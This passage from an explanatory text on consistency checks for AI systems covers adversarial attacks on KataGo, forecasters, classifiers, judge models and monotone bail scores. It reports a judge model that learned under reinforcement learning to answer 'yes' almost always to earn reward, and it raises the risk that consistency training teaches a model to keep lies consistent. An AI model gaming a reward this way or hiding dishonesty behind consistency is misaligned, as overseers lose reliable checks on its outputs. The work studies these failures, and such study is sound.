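The rules of Go don't establish that a stone is meaningless in the way that the rules of chess establish a board symmetry. Lan and colleagues therefore used a strong Go program running 800 simulations as an examiner, to confirm that the stones barely changed the estimated chance of winning. They also required the stones to lie inside one player's territory, where people can more easily see that the stones have no effect.

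The examiner might be confused by the same stones, so the researchers gave it a hint. They made it consider the move that was best before the stones were added. If $V$ is the estimated chance of winning for the player to move, $s'$ the altered position and $t$ the position after the old best move, the corrected estimate is

$$\max\bigl(V(s'),\; 1 - V(t)\bigr).$$

The second term is 1 minus the opponent's chance, because it is the opponent's turn after the move. The formula uses the directional rule from chess that a position is worth at least as much as any move available in it. With this hint, the examiner can be the same program that is being tested. Fluri and colleagues distinguish their work from this approach because they look for errors when nothing better than the tested system is available to evaluate it.

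### Training an opponent

A tester can also search over ways of playing instead of single positions. Wang et al. (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, trained a program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It won more than 99% of games when KataGo used no search, and more than 80% when KataGo searched enough to be nearly superhuman. Human amateurs easily beat the attacking program, which won against KataGo by getting it to end the game too early, while the score favoured the attacker.

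Lan and colleagues object that these wins depended on an unusual scoring rule, which counts stones that are bound to be captured as alive. Under normal scoring, KataGo would have won. A later version of the work, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), answers the objection with a different attack. The attacker leads KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones, which KataGo then fails to defend and loses. This worked even when KataGo examined up to 10 million positions per move. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without computer help.

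Unlike consistency checks, these attacks reveal an error through a lost game, which a tester can observe only because Go has a winner. No such result would reveal a bad bail decision. But the attacks are a reason for caution about the bound at the start of this section, because a program can perform superbly over a huge number of ordinary games and still lose almost every game against an opponent that has searched for its weaknesses.

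*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether developers could repair the fault. From December 2022, KataGo's developer had the program play a small share of its training games from hand-written positions based on the ring attack. The resulting program resisted the original attacker well. The researchers then trained new attackers against it. They also tried their own defence, which was nine rounds of training an attacker and KataGo to beat each other.

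| Version of KataGo | Attacker | Positions KataGo examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, with more such training | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
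| After nine rounds of defence | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |

The defences helped, since the attackers won less often against heavy search than in 2022. But training the new attacker in the last row took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program. The new ring attacks differ from the old ones in the ring's size, its position and the stones inside it. People find all the variants about equally easy to defend against, but each was partly new to KataGo.

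Rerunning the tests that exposed a fault is a poor way to check whether a repair worked. KataGo would have passed such a test in 2023. Only a new search against the repaired program revealed that it had learned to handle particular rings of stones but not rings in general. A bail model could have the same problem if its developer trained it on the exact records that a monotonicity check had flagged.

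The third defence used a different type of neural network. Tseng and colleagues trained a professional-level program with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's, but ring attacks beat it too. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might have explained KataGo's trouble with large rings, while a vision transformer can relate distant parts directly. The researchers now suspect that the training method is the cause. A program that learns only by playing against itself always faces an opponent with the same weaknesses, so it may rarely lose by misjudging a ring.

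## Whether more consistent systems are more accurate

If systems with fewer violations also tend to be more accurate, a tester can use consistency to rank them before anyone knows the correct answers. But making a particular system more consistent might not make it more accurate. For example, larger models could be better at both, and then consistency would predict accuracy without causing it.

### Ranking forecasters by their consistency

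Paleka and colleagues compared forecasters' consistency violations with their average Brier scores on questions that resolved between May and August 2024. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25. They built 15 forecasters from nine versions of language models, running most versions both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They then excluded any forecaster that scored worse than 0.25, which left at most 14, because weak forecasters that were also inconsistent would have inflated the correlation.

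The table gives the correlation between the Brier score and the size of the violations, measured as a trader's guaranteed profit. A positive number means the more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Rule | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chance that two events both happen | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording | 0.57 | 0.13 |
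| Implication | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Chance that at least one of two events happens | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

With 14 forecasters, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to be unlikely to arise by chance. The correlation for the implication rule, the monotonicity check in this set, is below that threshold on both kinds of question, while the correlation for the conditional-probability rule is well above it on both. The threshold is too low, however, because it assumes that the forecasters are independent, and two forecasters built on the same model are not.

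Paleka and colleagues call the correlation strong in their conference abstract, but that description fits some rules much better than others. The combined consistency score predicted accuracy only slightly better than MMLU, a general exam for language models. The forecasters' error rates on MMLU's college-level questions had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores. When the researchers measured violations with their statistical test instead of a trader's profit, the combined score's correlations rose to 0.85 and 0.66.

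Random variation could produce such correlations on its own, since a forecaster whose answers vary less from run to run will be both more accurate and more consistent. Yuan and colleagues averaged ten GPT-5.1 forecasts for each question. This improved the Brier score by 6.6% and cut the average wrong-way step in chains of related events by 53%, although the averaging did not use the relationships between questions.

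Learning to forecast may also improve consistency, but unevenly. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) compares Qwen3-8B, a small language model, before and after it was trained to forecast using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards better answers. On the questions for 2028, consistency violations fell by 15% overall and by 67% for implication, but increased for negation.

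Systems can also differ in skill without differing much in consistency. The neural and classical versions of Stockfish differed greatly in strength at equal search effort but broke the mirroring rule about equally often.

### One classifier that lost accuracy and one that gained

Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, studied two systems, Jev and Laya, that sort short texts. Each text has a specific label, such as "pay bill", and each label belongs to a broad category, such as "banking". A category's probability should equal the sum of its labels' probabilities, so it should never be lower than any one of them. Joy asked each system for the category and the label separately, for 2,500 texts from three datasets.

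Joy measured the disagreement by calculating how much probability would have to move between categories to make the two answers match. On average this was 0.22 to 0.35 for Jev, depending on the dataset, and 0.42 to 0.69 for Laya. Jev was also more accurate, choosing the right label for 72% to 91% of texts, compared with 23% to 29% for Laya. But two systems are too few to establish a correlation, and Jev's two answers differed most on the dataset where it was most accurate.

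Joy then rebuilt each label's probability from the answers about broad categories. For each category, the system gave probabilities for the labels inside it, assuming the text belonged to that category. Multiplying these by the category's probability gives a full set of label probabilities that agree exactly with the category probabilities.

| Dataset | Jev, asked directly | Jev, rebuilt | Laya, asked directly | Laya, rebuilt |
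|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (factual questions) | 72.2% | 60.4% | 28.8% | 34.4% |
| CLINC150 (user requests) | 91.0% | 68.1% | 23.1% | 44.4% |
| MASSIVE (user requests) | 83.3% | 66.9% | 23.8% | 33.0% |

Jev lost accuracy because its broad answers were often wrong. It gave "pay bill" a probability of 1 when asked to label a request for help with paying an electricity bill. When asked for the category, it favoured "utility" and gave "banking", which contains "pay bill", a probability of 0. The rebuilt probability of "pay bill" was therefore 0, and the final answer became "calculator". Laya had more trouble choosing directly from long lists of labels, so breaking the choice into steps helped it.

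Another way to make Jev's answers agree is to keep the label it chose directly and take the category from that label. On CLINC150 this would give the right category at least 91.0% of the time, compared with 68.3% when Jev was asked for the category. Resolving the same inconsistency can therefore lower or raise accuracy, depending on which answer is kept, and the consistency rule does not specify which to keep.

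Inconsistency may still help identify doubtful answers. In five of the six combinations of system and dataset, the direct and rebuilt probabilities disagreed more on texts where the direct answer was wrong. The exception was Jev on TREC, where the difference was small and went the other way.

### Prompting a model to consider the opposite question

Fluri and colleagues tried to make GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 more consistent using only instructions. They told each model to write the opposite of the question before answering both together. The model should then reason about the same pair of questions whether it is asked if something will happen or if it will not.

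| Strong violations | GPT-4, original | GPT-4, told to consider the opposite | GPT-3.5-turbo, original | GPT-3.5-turbo, told to consider the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 10.9% | 2.9% | 52.6% | 37.1% |
| Rewording | 12.5% | 17.3% | 30.8% | 41.3% |
| Bayes' rule | 58.8% | 68.6% | 68.6% | 51.0% |

GPT-4's strong violations on negation fell from 19 to 5 out of 175 questions, a drop too large to be chance. Its strong violations on rewording rose from 13 to 18 out of 104, which could easily be chance, although GPT-3.5-turbo got worse on rewording too. The results for Bayes' rule moved in opposite directions. Fluri and colleagues call this a small bit of evidence that improving one kind of consistency need not improve the others.

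They also told the models to rewrite each question in a standard form before answering, but this did not reduce rewording violations in either model. The experiment could not show whether any of these instructions improved accuracy, because nobody yet knew the answers.

### Adjusting forecasts until nobody can profit

Paleka and colleagues corrected the forecasts after the model had made them. Their program takes a question, generates a related one and asks the model for both forecasts. It then moves the forecasts to the consistent values where a trader betting against them would have no guaranteed profit left. For a question with forecast $p$ and a rewording with forecast $q$, the adjusted forecast $p'$ is the average on the log-odds scale:

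$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right).$$

One adjustment does not guarantee consistency. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 for a question, 0.6 for a rewording of it and 0.7 for a rewording of the rewording. The program uses the second forecast to adjust the first to about 0.55. When someone asks the reworded question, it uses the third forecast to adjust the second from 0.6 to about 0.65. The two answers are still about 10 percentage points apart.

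Repeating the process on its own results brings the answers closer to consistency, but the cost rises quickly. With all ten rules, one round takes 49 model calls per question and four rounds take $49^4$, or nearly 6 million. The researchers estimated that with GPT-4o-mini, one round would cost about 2 cents per question and four would cost about $2,500. They therefore tested only a few rules. The results below are for news questions after four rounds.

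| Rule used to adjust GPT-4o-mini | Failures of that rule | Implication failures | Average violation, all ten rules | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10% | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 43% to 9% | 3% | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Rewording | 27% to 3% | 2% | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and rewording | 43% to 6%, and 27% to 2% | 0% | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 27% to 20% | 6% | 0.017 | 0.173 |

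Under the expected-evidence rule, the forecast for an event should be a weighted average of two conditional forecasts, one assuming that some other event happens and one assuming that it does not. The weights are the probabilities of those two cases.

Every adjustment reduced failures of the rule it used, but adjusting for negation increased failures of other rules. Failures of the rule about two events both happening rose from 20% to 65%. Implication failures fell in all four cases, while accuracy improved in two and worsened in two. For this model, then, passing the monotonicity check more often did not show whether the forecasts had improved. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method does not reliably improve accuracy, or consistency on rules it was not aimed at.

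These losses are compatible with de Finetti's result that an inconsistent set of forecasts always has a consistent alternative with a lower squared error, because that result covers the total over the whole set. If Argentina wins the World Cup, moving both football forecasts to 0.45 raises the error on the cup question from 0.25 to about 0.30 and lowers the error on the group-stage question from 0.36 to about 0.30. The total falls, but the cup forecast gets worse. The Brier scores in the table cover only the original questions, not the related ones that the program generated, so they too can get worse while the total error falls.

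Adjusting for negation probably hurt accuracy because GPT-4o-mini was worse at answering negated questions. Averaging two estimates of the same probability rarely does worse than the average of their separate scores, so the estimate from the negated question must have been considerably less accurate than the original. Adjusting for rewording and expected evidence may have helped by reducing noise, as averaging ten runs did for GPT-5.1.

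### Revising forecasts with their reasoning

Yuan and colleagues trained their small model to make GPT-5.1's forecasts more accurate and more consistent while keeping them close to the originals. They compared it with several simpler methods.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in average wrong-way step |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −53% |
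| Moving to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without this training | +4.0% | −100% |

The two methods that removed every violation were the least accurate of the four. An untrained language model could easily produce consistent numbers, but its revised forecasts were less accurate than GPT-5.1's originals.

The 9.3% improvement is evidence that consistency and accuracy can rise together, but it doesn't show that one caused the other, because the training also rewarded accuracy. When the researchers removed the forecaster's reasoning from the input, the improvement fell to 2.7%, about the same as the improvement from replacing the forecasts with the nearest consistent ones. Most of the gain therefore seems to depend on the reasoning.

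### A judge that learned to say yes

A judge model decides whether another system's response breaks a set of rules. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six judge models on a simplified version of the 57 rules in OpenAI's published specification for its models. The paper treats a response that breaks one rule as breaking any set that contains that rule, so adding rules should never change a judge's verdict from "violation" to "no violation".

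Across 500 scenarios, the judges' verdicts on the full set of 57 rules contradicted their separate verdicts on the individual rules roughly 40% to 80% of the time. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged a response about giving melatonin to a ten-year-old for breaking the rule against regulated advice, but found no violation when it judged the same response against all 57 rules.

Making the judges write a verdict on every rule before the final verdict did not reliably reduce inconsistency. It lowered the rate from 63% to 47% for GPT-OSS-120B but raised it from 59% to 62% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

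The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-4-31B, rewarding it when its full-set verdict matched the one implied by its earlier verdicts on individual rules. On scenarios not used in training, its inconsistency rate fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. Training changed 36.4% of its full-set verdicts but only 3.7% of its verdicts on individual rules, and the model still used all three answers (yes, no and unsure).

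The same method also made Qwen3-8B much more consistent, but it changed 81.6% of the model's full-set verdicts, and afterwards the model almost always answered "yes" to the full set. This is an improvement by the researchers' measure, but a judge that finds a violation in nearly every response is of little use.

The training target itself may have encouraged this. If a judge wrongly reports a violation of each rule only 2% of the time, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among 57 rules is

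$$1 - 0.98^{57} \approx 68\%.$$

Combining the separate verdicts would then give "yes" for most harmless responses, so a model could earn a high reward by saying "yes" without reading the response closely.

These verdicts have no known correct answers, so the experiment could not measure accuracy. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that training the separate verdicts to match the full-set ones would have been equally valid. Some rules, such as "Be creative", may reasonably give way to others in context, and in those cases the full-set verdict could be better. Leniency caused by the surrounding rules is harder to defend for a strict safety rule.

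### Models that cannot break the rule

For records made up of numbers, a developer can choose a type of model that is monotone by construction. The simplest is a points system. Suppose a bail score gives 3 points for each felony, 2 for each missed hearing and 1 for each misdemeanour, and recommends detention at 6 points. A defendant with one felony and two misdemeanours has 5 points and gets bail. One more misdemeanour brings the score to 6. No addition to any record can ever lower the score, because

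$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

can only rise with the entries when no weight is negative. A program that learns the weights from data can work under the same restriction.

A ban on negative weights sometimes excludes good models. Suppose a model uses the total number of prior crimes, including misdemeanours, and the number of misdemeanours. If it adds 1 for each prior crime and subtracts 0.4 for each misdemeanour, a misdemeanour counts as 0.6 and any other crime as 1. An extra misdemeanour still raises the score, but the ban would exclude this model. The developer can avoid the problem by recording misdemeanours and other crimes separately.

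A decision tree can follow the rule if the learning program rejects any split that would predict lower risk for the longer record, and limits later splits so they cannot undo that order.

| | One prior offence | Two prior offences |
|---|---|---|
| People in the data | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffended | 22 (44%) | 8 (40%) |
| Unrestricted tree predicts | 44% | 40% |
| Monotone tree predicts | 43% | 43% |

The monotone tree fits these 70 people slightly worse. But if the true rates are 40% and 45%, its errors are about 3 and 2 percentage points, compared with 4 and 5 for the unrestricted tree. Whenever the true rates are in the expected order, merging the two groups brings the predictions closer to the true rates overall, for the same geometric reason that moving the football forecasts to 0.45 lowered their total error. If the true rates are 44% and 40%, the restriction makes the predictions worse.

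An apparent loss of accuracy can also come from the data. In the earlier example where detention made defendants with longer records look safer, a monotone model would fit the recorded outcomes worse than an unrestricted one. It also wouldn't recover the true risks of 10% and 20%, because its best fit would give both groups the same prediction, somewhere between the recorded 8% and 4%.

A neural network is monotone if none of its weights is negative and the output of each unit rises or stays level as its input rises. With ReLU units, however, this also prevents the risk from levelling off. The function

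$$2\max(0,x) - 2\max(0,x-5)$$

rises until the fifth offence and then stays at 10, so it never moves the wrong way, but it needs a negative weight. The method that Liu, Han and colleagues developed for certifying monotone networks can accept such a function, because it checks the slopes of the finished network instead of the signs of its weights.

Forecasts can similarly be guaranteed consistent by moving them to the nearest consistent values. In the comparison by Yuan and colleagues, this came with a 2.8% improvement in the Brier score instead of a loss. The guarantee covers only questions that the program adjusts together, so a later forecast for a related question could still conflict with the adjusted ones.

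All of these methods are hard to apply to free text because it has no single input for the number of convictions. "Two prior convictions", "convicted in 2019 and again in 2022" and a long account of two trials can describe the same history, and a language model uses the same weights to read all three. A developer could have a language model extract the entries from a case file and pass them to a monotone score, but the guarantee would cover only the step from entries to score. If the model overlooked a conviction in the longer file, the score could still fall. The score would also ignore anything in the file that has no entry, such as the reason for a missed hearing.

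### When the check becomes the target

A consistency score can indicate accuracy among systems that nobody trained to pass the check, but it can stop doing so once developers train for it. Economists call this Goodhart's law. Paleka and colleagues warn of it because their adjusted forecasters became more consistent without reliably becoming more accurate. For GPT-4o-mini, the average negation violation fell from 0.036 to 0.004 while the Brier score worsened, so a tester who checked only negation would have wrongly concluded that the forecasts had improved.

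A forecaster that always answers 50% can satisfy several rules, but Paleka and colleagues expect that it would be hard for a system to satisfy many different rules without a consistent picture of the world. They suggest drawing rules at random for each question during training, or training a second program to create checks that the forecaster is likely to fail. The second idea has the same limit as the defences in Go, where KataGo learned to resist the attacks it had trained against but still lost to new ones.

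Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency tests might also help to detect dishonest answers, assuming that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. But a model trained for consistency might learn to keep false answers consistent too, and the tests would then detect fewer lies.

A developer who trains a model on some rules can reserve others for testing. Comparing how often the model gives each answer before and after training also helps, and Liao and colleagues noticed the problem with Qwen3-8B this way. Neither precaution measures accuracy, so forecasting models still need testing on questions that have resolved. Bail decisions have no such record of correct answers, so a developer who trains a model to pass the bail check has no equally direct way to find out whether its decisions have improved.
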